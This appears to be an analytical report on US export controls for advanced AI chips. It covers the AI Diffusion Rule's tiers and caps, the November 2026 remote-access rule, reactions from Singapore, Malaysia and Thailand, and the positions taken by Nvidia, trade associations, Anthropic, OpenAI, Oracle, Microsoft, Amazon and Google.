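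Megaspeed is a doubtful example of a buyer that the tiers' cap would have stopped. Companies did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, so most of its direct sales to the company must have taken place before the cap could have applied. An enforced cap could still have limited any later purchases through middlemen.

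### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, eight days after the disclosure about Jensen Huang, and it took effect on publication three days later. Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", so the scandal probably affected its timing more than its contents. According to a Semafor report that Stan cites, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had repeatedly delayed adding Singapore to the list of restricted countries until his department was criticized. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is an unusual description for an agency to give of its own regulation, and it fits the report that the Commerce Department was reluctant. BIS is accepting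 comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt as long as the seller files reports. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

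Anyone supplying chips to a data center abroad also needs a license if they know that it will give companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country remote access to a large amount of computing power. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is very likely, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking. The threshold is about 760 H100s, less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let any Tier 2 buyer import each year without a license. That many chips draw roughly one megawatt of power, a tiny part of what a modern data center uses.

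The remote-access control is hard to avoid. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", so an operator can't split one Chinese customer's work among connected buildings to stay below the threshold. An operator also needs a license for the change of use if its data center starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips are delivered, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. Operators who were already doing this before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The 90 days apply only to these existing services, although Garekar, writing on the day of the announcement, described them as the delay before the whole rule took effect.

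BIS will consider applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users of a social network or shopping site. The exemption should spare part of the Chinese business in Johor, where some data centers run social media and e-commerce, according to Mustaffa's industry sources. It may be hard to enforce, because customers can use the same chips to train language models.

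Plants that make or package advanced chips must generally presume that a chip is a controlled AI processor unless they can show that it is not. The rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. This restriction appears to be aimed mainly at Chinese designers who order chips through third countries, but it also applies to designers in Singapore and Malaysia.

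BIS formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions, and the rule's control on exporting the trained parameters of advanced AI models. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept one exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its control over chips made abroad with American technology.

BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. The AI Diffusion Rule had offered governments a higher cap if they cooperated, whereas under the new rule cooperation mainly spares them further penalties.

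### Replies from the region

Singapore defended its reputation and asked for its own arrangement. Within hours, two ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring how to "facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies", according to Garekar. They added that the country does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls. Teo discussed the matter with Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state. By 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access, according to the headline of CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). They published no exemption or timetable.

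Garekar expects a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can import chips freely while their local competitors must apply for licenses. The European Commission made much the same complaint, but Singapore has not pressed the point publicly.

Malaysia's response was more mixed. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply. He was also asking American officials for clarification, especially about licensing and services to third parties, and planned to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington had formally explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). When BIS blacklisted the Megaspeed companies, the Malaysian Investment Development Authority said it would advise data centers not to host them, lease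 them space or provide them with services. The ministry corrected BIS's listing of PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, saying it was not a Malaysian company. Tan identifies it as the Indonesian subsidiary.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer line in parliament on 1 December. He said he had told Trump at a recent meeting in Manila that Malaysia would accept American conditions for American companies but would not let Washington stop Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia. "We will not agree to conditions that go beyond this threshold," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

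Anwar's account doesn't match the November rule very well. He described a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could be exported only to the United States. The rule mainly restricts advanced chips coming into Malaysia and their use by Chinese customers, and it exempts American buyers from the country license. Anwar may have meant a separate point in the trade negotiations, or he may have described the rule loosely. Under the rule, a Chinese company can still invest in Malaysia but will find it harder to get American chips there, whether or not Malaysia agrees.

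Thailand accepted the requirement most readily. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that the country was prepared and did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" to China, according to Ang. She promised to scrutinize companies more closely, particularly data centers. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it would affect investment. Ang reports official replies only from Southeast Asia, not Brazil. None of the seven blacklisted companies is Brazilian, so the Megaspeed case does less to explain why Brazil was listed.

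Data-center investors reacted faster than the governments. The head of a property consultancy in Johor told Mustaffa that capital had become "more selective" but had not left, and that funding could be hard to find for projects dependent on Chinese customers. The former project manager in Shanghai was more pessimistic, saying that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". His estimate matches the share of power he believed operators had reserved for Chinese clients, so it assumes that nearly all of those clients would leave and nobody would replace them. Google, which Anwar says has a $15 billion project in Malaysia, needs no license and could take over some of the space.

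### From a cap to a license requirement

Of the Tier 2 countries that could buy freely before 2025, only a few came under new licensing when BIS repealed the tiers. In Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel, only the remote-access control replaced the cap, and that control also applies in Germany and Japan. In the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, a license requirement replaced the cap, and whether this leaves them better off depends on the buyer.

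| Buyer in Malaysia or Singapore | AI Diffusion Rule, if enforced | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local company, small order | No license up to about 1,700 H100s a year | License |
| Local company, large order | License, presumed approved up to the country cap; more with national approval | License, with no fixed maximum |
| American cloud company | At most 7% of its computing power in the country, with universal approval | No license, but the seller must report |
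| Chinese company renting chips | No separate limit in the country cap | License for the supplier above about 760 H100s |

American cloud companies gained the most. Local universities and start-ups lost the small-order exemption, which appears to have ended with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Large local operators no longer have a fixed limit and can in theory import any number of chips, but they don't know how many they will be allowed. A license can also take months, as it did for G42 in Abu Dhabi. G42 can now import chips without a license, while a Singaporean company that previously needed no license must apply for one.

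The new list supports the Polish, Swiss and Indian objection that the tiers restricted many countries with no known smuggling problem, because BIS named only five places where diversion worried it enough to require a new license. The list also weakens any claim that the risk in Southeast Asia was imaginary. Some of the strongest evidence of that risk comes from the region's own authorities, who charged the men in the server case and found the empty racks.

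The cap limited the number of chips, so it did not directly address either problem. The alleged smuggling depended on false statements about the buyer, and the renting depended on who the customers were. The November rule deals with the customers directly, but enforcing it requires finding out who really owns them, which a shell company can hide for years. A numerical cap limits the damage even when inspectors are fooled.

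Nothing has fully replaced the AI Diffusion Rule in its other purpose, which was to keep smuggling from moving to uncontrolled countries. If smugglers leave Johor for Vietnam or India, BIS can add those countries to the list, but only after it notices the shift.

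## Nvidia and the chip industry's associations

Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for graphics processors, according to *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025), so the AI Diffusion Rule's caps on chip imports by countries such as Malaysia and Poland would have applied mostly to Nvidia's sales. Nvidia attacked the rule in unusually harsh terms. The chip industry's associations objected too, though some asked mainly for more time. Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, wanted Washington to keep much of the system.

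### What Nvidia stood to lose

Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $130.5 billion for fiscal 2025, which ended on 26 January 2025, more than double the previous year's. According to a summary of its annual report by Game Industry Library, 53% of that revenue came from outside the United States. Nvidiarecorded sales by billing address in that report, so an American company's order billed to a Singapore office counted as foreign. It now uses the location of the customer's headquarters. The table uses the newer figures, from *Segment Information* in Nvidia's fiscal 2026 report.

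| Customer's headquarters | Fiscal 2025 | Share | Fiscal 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $77.5 billion | 59% | $149.6 billion | 69% |
| Taiwan | $23.6 billion | 18% | $42.3 billion | 20% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $25.0 billion | 19% | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Other | $4.4 billion | 3% | $4.3 billion | 2% |

Customers based outside the United States and China accounted for $28 billion, or 21%, of Nvidia's sales in fiscal 2025. Most of that came from Taiwan, a Tier 1 country whose manufacturers build Nvidia's chips into servers and sell them on. The table has no line for Tier 2, and its "Other" line includes Tier 1 countries such as Japan and Germany, so companies based in Tier 2 bought less than $4.4 billion directly, or about 3% of sales. Demand from Tier 2 was higher than this, because a Taiwanese server sold to a Malaysian company counts under Taiwan, and an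 American cloud company's data center in Johor counts under the United States.

Nvidia had more to lose in later years. At $25,000 a chip, the 500,000 chips a year that the UAE reportedly negotiated in May 2025 would bring in $12.5 billion, nearly a tenth of fiscal 2025 revenue. But such sales were slow to arrive. In fiscal 2026, a year in which the cap never applied, Nvidia's revenue grew by $85 billion. American customers accounted for $72 billion of the increase, while revenue in the "Other" category fell slightly.

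Sales to even small foreign buyers also matter to Nvidia because they add developers and installed machines. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025) says that growth in both strengthens its "ecosystem", the software tools built around its chips. Programmers who learn a competitor's tools may stay with them.

Investors seem to have valued the rule's end highly. Nvidia's shares closed up more than 3% on the day in May when news of the planned withdrawal came out, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers*. Nvidia was worth well over $2 trillion, so the rise added at least $60 billion to its value, many times what Tier 2 companies were spending directly. Investors may have been counting on future Gulf orders, or they may just have been relieved that the new administration was listening to Nvidia.

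### Nvidia's statement of 13 January

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, published the company's response on the day BIS announced the rule. Nvidia argued that the rule covered ordinary computing and would cause the United States to lose its technological lead without making the country safer. The company gave no sales figures and named no project that the rule would harm.

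Finkle wrote that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". This is partly right, because the controls depend heavily on a chip's performance and the most powerful gaming cards exceed the threshold. But most buyers of such cards, including gamers in Poland, would not have needed a license, because the small-order exemption or other exceptions for chips not meant for data centers would have covered them.

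The government's account was also one-sided. Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* quotes an official who said the rule would speed up construction by removing long licensing delays, even for small quantities. That was true in the Gulf, but most other Tier 2 countries had never needed licenses.

Finkle's weakest claim is that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". A cap at least limits the damage from smuggling, which he did not discuss. He also ignored the aim of keeping the largest computing clusters in the United States or allied countries. He could reasonably have argued that the security gains were too small to justify the cost.

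The claim about American leadership is harder to judge because Finkle barely explained it. He wrote that America wins through innovation, competition and "sharing our technologies with the world", and accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes", but he named no competitor that would benefit. The trade associations warned more specifically that customers who could not buy enough American chips would turn to other suppliers, especially Chinese ones. That argument depends on how many chips those suppliers could deliver.

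Finkle also called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass". The published document had 168 pages, and Breaking Defense suspected he had seen a different version.

### Praise for Trump and direct lobbying

Trump was due to take office a week later, and companies had 120 days to comply, so his administration would decide what happened to the rule. Finkle credited the first Trump administration with laying "the foundation for America's current strength and success in AI" and looked forward to a "return" to policies that strengthened American leadership. Breaking Defense called the statement a direct appeal to the incoming president.

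Nvidia's praise of Trump's first administration omitted its restrictions on sales of chip-making equipment to China. In April, Anthropic praised that administration for this kind of policy while defending the rule that Nvidia wanted repealed.

Speaking so bluntly was new for Nvidia, which had usually left policy arguments to its trade associations. Goldman cites data from OpenSecrets, which tracks corporate lobbying, showing that the company spent $90,000 lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. Even the higher figure was tiny for a company with $60.9 billion in revenue that fiscal year. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, endorsed neither candidate in the 2024 election. Asked in a December 2024 interview about new controls on chip-making equipment, he said his interactions with the Biden administration had been "great". A month later he said he "would be delighted" to visit Trump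 at Mar-a-Lago.

Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, also had personal access to Trump, which lobbying budgets don't measure. He met Trump at the White House on 31 January 2025. On 30 April, in Washington, he publicly urged the administration to revise the rule so that American AI technology would spread faster. After the administration withdrew the rule, he called US chip controls a failure at a trade show in Taipei in May and praised Trump for abandoning the tiers. His criticism covered more than Tier 2, as Nvidia had just taken a $4.5 billion charge because of new limits on selling its H20 chip to China (Nvidia, 2025).

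### What the associations asked for

The associations wanted different things, and some changed their emphasis between the rule's draft and its publication. In December 2024 five of them sent the White House a letter, *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024). The signatories were TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA). They opposed country caps outright, complained that nobody had properly consulted them, and doubted that BIS had enough staff to run a worldwide licensing system.

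ITI, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, was more cautious when it wrote alone. In a letter of 7 January to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, it warned of "potential risks" to American leadership but asked only that she issue the measure as a proposal first, according to Reuters' *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access*. Its members may have found it easier to agree that the rule was being rushed, because the largest cloud companies could hope for universal validated end user status, which smaller ones would struggle to get.

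SEMI, which represents makers of chip-manufacturing equipment and materials, did not sign the December letter. On 13 January it joined ITI, SIA and three other groups in signing *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), a letter to Biden that focuses on procedure and does not mention tiers or country caps. The groups asked Biden to "immediately cease publication" of last-minute regulations. BIS had published the tier rule a few hours earlier, so the request could affect only later rules, including one the groups expected on high-bandwidth memory for AI chips.

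Raimondo replied that her department had "taken pains" to consult the industry, and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said agencies had considered the industry's views over eight months, according to Export Compliance Daily.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) also complained about haste. In *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), its president, John Neuffer, said he was "deeply disappointed" by a major policy change days before a presidential transition. But SIA later made the most detailed case against the rule itself, to the new administration. TechNet took a milder line in March. Its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), addressed to Raimondo's successor, opposed the caps but listed "positive aspects" that the administration should keep, including licence-free access for Tier 1, flexibility on small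 purchases and setting controls by country.

| Date | From | Main objection | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | TechNet, CCIA, ITI, SIA, SIIA | Country caps and lack of consultation | Reconsider the draft |
| 7 January 2025 | ITI | Haste | Publish a proposal first |
| 13 January 2025 | ITI, SEMI, SIA and three others | Haste and lack of consultation | Stop issuing last-minute rules |
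| 20 March 2025 | TechNet | Country caps | Revise the rule, keep parts of it |
| 15 April 2025 | SIA | Tiers, caps and worldwide licensing | Rethink the whole rule |

TechNet wanted Washington to offer countries more computing power through security agreements between governments. The Biden rule already allowed such agreements, but only to double a country's cap. TechNet also repeated a complaint from December that exporters would have to collect global sales data, even from foreign competitors. That complaint seems to apply only to the draft, since under the published rule BIS itself would count shipments against each cap.

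### SIA's objections in detail

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, filed its comments a month before the 15 May deadline. Companies had to comply that same day, so comments filed at the deadline would have come too late to change the rule before it applied to them.

SIA asked why BIS had drawn up a new list of favored countries when US export law already had groups of low-risk countries. It also found the rule's placement of "more than twenty NATO allies" in Tier 2 inexplicable. The correct number is nineteen, but the objection is still valid because BIS gave only general criteria for Tier 1 and did not show how Poland or Czechia failed them.

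The association also predicted that the caps would distort competition. Companies would apply for more chips than they needed, partly to block rivals, and a single large cloud company could use up a country's whole allotment. This last risk applied only to companies without universal status. SIA also complained that if a chip failed and no existing exception covered its replacement, the new chip could count against the cap even though the country's computing power had not grown.

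SIA's most technical objection concerns a second BIS rule, published a day after the AI Diffusion Rule, which presumed that modern logic chips are controlled AI processors. Chips often cross several borders before they are finished, first as wafers and then as separate dies for packaging. SIA warned that each stage could count against a national cap, so countries with large packaging industries might exceed their caps without running any AI. The warning may be overstated, because BIS had written an exception for manufacturing that should have covered much of this traffic. SIA considered the exception too narrow because it left out repair and refurbishment.

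The limit on small orders was also becoming outdated as chips grew more powerful. Some SIA members had seen the processing power of their products rise nearly fourfold in two years, and Nvidia's chips show a similar increase. The yearly allowance of 1,700 H100s was equivalent to only about 750 B200s or 450 GB300s. A hospital or university buying one data-center system would still have been well below the limit, but a mid-sized cloud company could have reached it quickly.

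### Anthropic's case for keeping the rule

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disagreed with nearly all of this. In March 2025 it called for stronger chip controls, a position that Semafor contrasted with Nvidia's and Microsoft's. On 29 April it defended the rule by name in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It asked the administration to keep the rule in force while revising it, arguing that a pause would give Chinese companies time to stockpile chips.

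Anthropic began its submission with the observation that AI models improve with the computing power used to train them. It expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or 2027, so it thought even a short delay could matter. It quoted the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, who said that lack of access to high-end chips was his company's main constraint. It also cited the research group Epoch AI's finding that since late 2021 American developers had increased their training compute fivefold a year and Chinese developers threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by a factor of about 4.6 every three years.

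This is weaker support for the tiers than it looks. The slowdown in China began in late 2021, but Washington did not restrict sales of advanced AI chips there until autumn 2022, so the controls can't have started it. Any later effect came from controls on China itself. To justify a worldwide rule, Anthropic still needed to show that enough chips were reaching China through other countries, and it relied on smuggling cases to do so.

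Anthropic's argument about where companies build data centers is stronger. Chips and electrical equipment were scarce, so a data center in Abu Dhabi might mean one fewer in Texas. Without limits, construction would move abroad, as Anthropic thought solar panel and battery production had. The same scarcity weakens Nvidia's complaint, because if Nvidia could sell every chip it made, the caps would have changed who got the chips more than how many it sold, at least for a few years.

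Anthropic had an interest too, because it needed large amounts of computing power and limits on foreign buyers would have left more for American developers. The caps also did not restrict its sales of access to Claude over the internet.

The company nevertheless agreed with some of the critics about the tiers. It proposed letting Tier 2 countries with good data-center security and technology controls move up a tier or obtain more chips, possibly by signing agreements with Washington. Before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies, countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to match US export controls, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

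Anthropic and SIA wanted opposite changes to the limit for small orders. Anthropic asked BIS to lower it from about $40 million worth of chips, without proposing a new number, because smugglers could place repeated orders just below it. The limit was annual, so a single company could not have gained by splitting its purchases, but a smuggler with several apparently unrelated shell companies could have. Like SIA and TechNet, Anthropic worried that BIS lacked resources, but it asked for more enforcement funding rather than a simpler rule.

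### The quarrel over smuggling

Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a public summary of the company's position, mentions smugglers who hid processors in a false pregnancy belly and packed graphics chips with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these examples as tall tales about large, heavy equipment and said that American companies should focus on innovation.

Nvidia had a point about Anthropic's examples. According to the title of the article Anthropic cites for the false pregnancy, the woman was carrying more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, which are ordinary PC parts, not AI chips. Another case in the submission involved 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million, sent to China through a South Korean company. That is about $226 per chip, so they can't have been comparable to H100s.

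The strongest example in Anthropic's submission was the Singapore fraud prosecution. Anthropic overstated it by writing that prosecutors alleged a scheme to supply DeepSeek, when the charges concern lies to server suppliers. The prosecution still shows why Nvidia's answer missed the larger problem. A company that gives a false address for its data center can ship heavy servers as ordinary freight without hiding them.

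Anthropic did not change its position after the withdrawal. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed much of it but again called for strict export controls.

### OpenAI's plan for a larger Tier 1

OpenAI took a middle position six weeks before Anthropic's submission. Its vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), asked the White House to keep three tiers but move many more countries into the first. Tier 1 would include American allies and other countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and posed little risk of diversion. Tier 2 would shrink to countries with a record of letting controlled chips or other American technology reach Tier 3, and those countries would get help to move up. He also wanted to end country caps on computing power.

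Just Security reports that Google was more concerned about its own business, asking the administration to avoid "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers.

OpenAI's plan would have addressed Poland's complaint, since Poland had no known record of diversion. It is also closer than any of the associations' letters to BIS's November 2026 rule, which singled out countries by diversion risk. The plan's political test would have been harder to apply. Lehane wanted Tier 1 countries to use AI in ways that gave their citizens more freedom, but two months later OpenAI joined an absolute monarchy, the UAE, in the Stargate project there.

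## Oracle, Microsoft and the other cloud providers

Cloud companies buy AI chips, install them in data centers around the world and rent out the computing power. The AI Diffusion Rule limited the share of their AI computing power that American cloud companies with universal approval could install abroad. The effect on each company depended on where its chips already were and where it planned to install more. Oracle wanted Washington to withdraw the whole rule, while Microsoft wanted to keep the security requirements and remove the caps. Amazon and Google also objected, but much more briefly.

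### Oracle's case against the whole rule

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, attacked the rule in three posts on the company's website, two of them before BIS had issued it. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, published on 19 December, Glueck (2024) responded to a leaked draft. He thought the country caps were its worst feature because BIS had assumed that buyers had no other supplier. He argued that because graphics processors work in large groups, a customer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, which he called "Mario's Law" after the video game. This is roughly right, but it also supports limiting total computing power, as BIS did. The argument helps Glueck's case against the caps only if Chinese manufacturers had enough weaker chips to sell.

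The December post also lists the twenty countries that the draft would have favored, including Poland and Switzerland. Glueck still counted twenty on 5 January, but the list BIS published on 13 January had eighteen, so both countries apparently lost their places in the last few days. A long-standing weakness in their export controls is therefore a less likely explanation for their ranking, since officials had presumably considered that when they wrote the draft.

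Glueck found it absurd that the draft controlled a closed AI model but exempted the same model if its developer released it openly. The exemption had some logic, since nobody can recall a model once anyone can download it. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) explain in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the published rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the best open one. The control therefore applied only to closed models that went beyond what was freely available.

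In his second post, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) described the controls Oracle would accept. He wrote that the United States had to control two uses of AI abroad: developing weapons of mass destruction and training "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, which might lead to artificial general intelligence. He argued that BIS could have written a rule for these and other high-risk uses and named the restricted users of very large numbers of chips. Instead, he complained, it was regulating nearly all commercial cloud computing, including hospital systems and banks' fraud checks. He saw little risk of missing a frontier project, because data centers with hundreds of thousands of chips draw so much power that they are easy to detect.

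Such a rule would have spared most ordinary customers. But the same chips can run a bank's fraud checks one year and train a frontier model the next, so BIS would have had to keep watching what operators and their customers did. The data centers that worried Glueck were also very large. A control that began at hundreds of thousands of chips would have missed the training of GPT-4, for which OpenAI used roughly 25,000.

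Glueck's most practical complaint was about the security standard for approved operators. It was based on FedRAMP High, the US government's requirements for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. He wrote that these requirements include yearly outside audits and specific staffing and access controls. Oracle had been through the process, and he warned that it was "not for the faint of heart". He added that thousands of commercial data centers had never had a reason to meet the requirements.

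In his third post, *America Last*, published on 4 February, Glueck (2025) went further and claimed that no data center abroad could comply, because one FedRAMP High control requires sites to be under US jurisdiction. This is probably a misreading. The BIS regulation requires security "consistent with" FedRAMP High, and BIS is unlikely to have intended a condition that no foreign site could meet, since the purpose of the approval was to let companies build abroad.

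His broader point is stronger, since the standard applied to an approved company's data centers whether they held a frontier model or a retailer's stock records. But BIS had a reason for strict security. On ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim of the think tank RAND explained that the requirements were also meant to protect the trained parameters of advanced models. Someone who steals those parameters no longer needs the chips used to produce them.

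Glueck also called the exemption for small orders "almost meaningless" and said country-specific caps governed it. The published rule instead gave each buyer its own allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year. That was plenty for most banks or hospitals buying their own servers, but would fill only about 2.4 megawatts of a cloud company's data centers. If those customers rented from Oracle, their chips counted as Oracle's. The complaint was therefore fair from Oracle's point of view, though Glueck did not repeat it in February.

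By then Glueck was concentrating on the limits for approved American companies, which he called the "50/25/7 percent" rule. A company could put up to 50% of its AI computing power abroad, up to 25% in Tier 2 countries and up to 7% in any one of them. Glueck divided 25 by 7 and concluded that the limits shrank 143 countries to "three and a half". This is true only if a company builds up to the maximum in each country. A company could also have put 1% in each of 25 countries, though small markets might not have been worth the trouble.

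He also pointed out that these limits rose with a company's purchases at home. If Oracle installed more chips in Texas to run accounting software, it could install more in Saudi Arabia, although the risk of diversion there had not changed. He exaggerated slightly by counting any gaming chip, since only chips above the export-control threshold qualified. His argument is convincing as a criticism of an anti-smuggling measure, but BIS also wanted to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and a percentage limit is a natural way to do that.

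Glueck wrote that data-center locations "are driven by infrastructure, like power and bandwidth". Defenders of the rule saw this as the problem because, as Harithas warned, some of those locations would be hard to shield from Beijing's influence.

Oracle supported some export controls. Glueck praised restrictions on China's access to chip-making technology and wrote that American industry would accept more controls of that kind. He wanted the new administration to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and propose a new one after consulting the industry, because he complained that BIS had not consulted it.

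### The claim that the market would shrink by 80%

In his January post, Glueck wrote that the rule shrank the worldwide market open to American chip companies by 80% and gave the lost part to China. He showed no calculation and supported the number only with a footnote to a Wall Street Journal article.

He may have been counting countries, which gives Nepal the same weight as the United States. By his own figures in February, 143 of about 185 countries, or 77%, were in Tier 2.

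Sales figures suggest a much smaller loss, since companies based in Tier 2 directly bought at most about 3% of what Nvidia sold in fiscal 2025. That figure leaves out chips that American cloud companies installed in Tier 2 countries, so the location of the chips is a better measure of the possible loss. Heim thought BIS surely knew, when it set the percentages, that more than 75% of AI computing power was already in Tier 1. If he was right, American chip companies would have lost less than a quarter of the market even if they had lost every Tier 2 customer, and the rule still allowed many sales to Tier 2.

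Patel and colleagues, who track individual data centers, also found that most existing and planned AI capacity was in Tier 1. They thought the rule might not greatly reduce total chip shipments, because companies would build elsewhere. But on the ChinaTalk podcast, Dylan Patel said companies could not simply move every chip to Western countries, because those countries were short of data-center space.

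The same analysis estimates that AI chips would account for more than 5 gigawatts of data-center capacity in Tier 2 countries by 2027. At 1.4 kilowatts and $25,000 per H100, that is about 3.6 million chips worth $90 billion. The rule threatened only part of this capacity, but losing even a fraction of it would have been serious. For the loss to reach 80% of the world market, however, American companies would also have had to lose most of their sales in Tier 1, where the rule changed little.

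### Microsoft asks for repairs

In January, Microsoft said it was "confident" that it could "comply fully" with the rule, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal*. Six weeks later, on 27 February, its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to change it. Microsoft could comply with the rule and still want a better one, and by then there was a new administration to persuade. Smith began his request by praising a speech by Vice President Vance.

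Smith's post for Microsoft, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, proposed keeping some parts of the rule and removing others. He wanted to keep what he called its qualitative provisions, which required certified, secure data centers, obliged their operators to guard against diversion, and kept adversaries from using advanced AI services. He suggested strengthening these provisions by giving the Commerce Department more resources to approve companies faster and catch smugglers.

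He wanted to remove the quantitative limits and to stop putting "American friends and allies" in Tier 2. His examples were Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, all places where Microsoft and other American companies had significant data-center operations. He did not say how Washington should decide which countries counted as friends. The list seems to reflect the industry's markets more than a security test, and it includes Singapore and Indonesia, which BIS later singled out for their diversion risk.

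Smith's main commercial argument was that a company moving to Microsoft's cloud needs to be confident that it can buy more computing power there in five years. He wrote that customers in Tier 2 countries were already worried about this before any limit had taken effect, but he gave no example of a customer who had left. Still, the argument applies even to countries that haven't reached their cap, so it fits places like Poland better than a complaint about chip numbers does.

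Smith then turned to Poland. The week before, he had been in Warsaw with Prime Minister Donald Tusk to announce a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centers, which would use electrical generators made in Indiana. Smith pointed out the irony that Trump was pressing Europe to buy more American goods while the rule left Polish leaders unsure whether they could buy American chips. He connected this to another Trump priority, reducing a trade deficit of nearly a trillion dollars.

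The rule would hardly have threatened the project, though the example was well chosen for its audience. If Microsoft had spent the entire $700 million on chips, which it clearly would not have done, it could have bought 28,000 H100s. As an approved company, it would have needed only 400,000 worldwide to keep those 28,000 within the 7% limit. Those 400,000 would have cost $10 billion, an eighth of the $80 billion it planned to spend on AI infrastructure that year. Microsoft had also announced the expansion while the rule was still on the books.

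The effect on the trade deficit was also tiny. The full $700 million is 0.07% of $1 trillion, and only the goods Microsoft bought in the United States for the project would have counted as American exports. Many such projects could add up, but Smith gave no estimate for the industry.

Smith also wrote that more than half of the $80 billion would go to the United States and that the "solid majority" of Microsoft's computing power would remain there. He meant this to show that building abroad did not come at America's expense. It also implied that Microsoft expected to meet the 50% requirement without changing its plans. But the limits on Tier 2 countries could still affect the company, particularly in countries such as the UAE, where it was working with G42.

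His proposal suited Microsoft very well because it would have removed the limits on the company's growth abroad but kept security standards that a large, experienced operator could meet more easily than a small one. That advantage doesn't make the standards wrong, since dropping them along with the caps would have left Washington with little control over how operators protected exported chips. Oracle's proposal would have dropped both until BIS wrote a new rule.

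### Shorter objections from Amazon and Google

Hours after Smith published his post, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in a television interview that Amazon shared the concern about limits on "certain countries who are natural allies of the US", as reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025). He argued that these countries would need more chips, and that if the United States did not supply them, it would give up the business and the relationships to others. He added that he did not know how the administration felt about the rule.

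In the quoted remarks, Jassy named no country, proposed no new wording, and did not say whether Amazon wanted to keep the security standards. In March, companies could respond in writing to a White House request for advice on its AI Action Plan. PYMNTS's summary of the submissions, *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, mentions Amazon's interest in access to chips and cloud services but lists nothing about the AI Diffusion Rule for Amazon or Microsoft. Amazon does not seem to have made the rule a public priority, although it belonged to the trade association ITI, which had opposed the rule's hasty publication.

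In its 13 March submission, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google supported the rule's national-security goals but was concerned that its effects "may be counterproductive". It also complained of disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers, without specifying them. It did not ask for the rule to be repealed or for Tier 1 to be enlarged. Fortune (2025) reported that Google didn't like the rule "at all", which is much stronger than what the company wrote.

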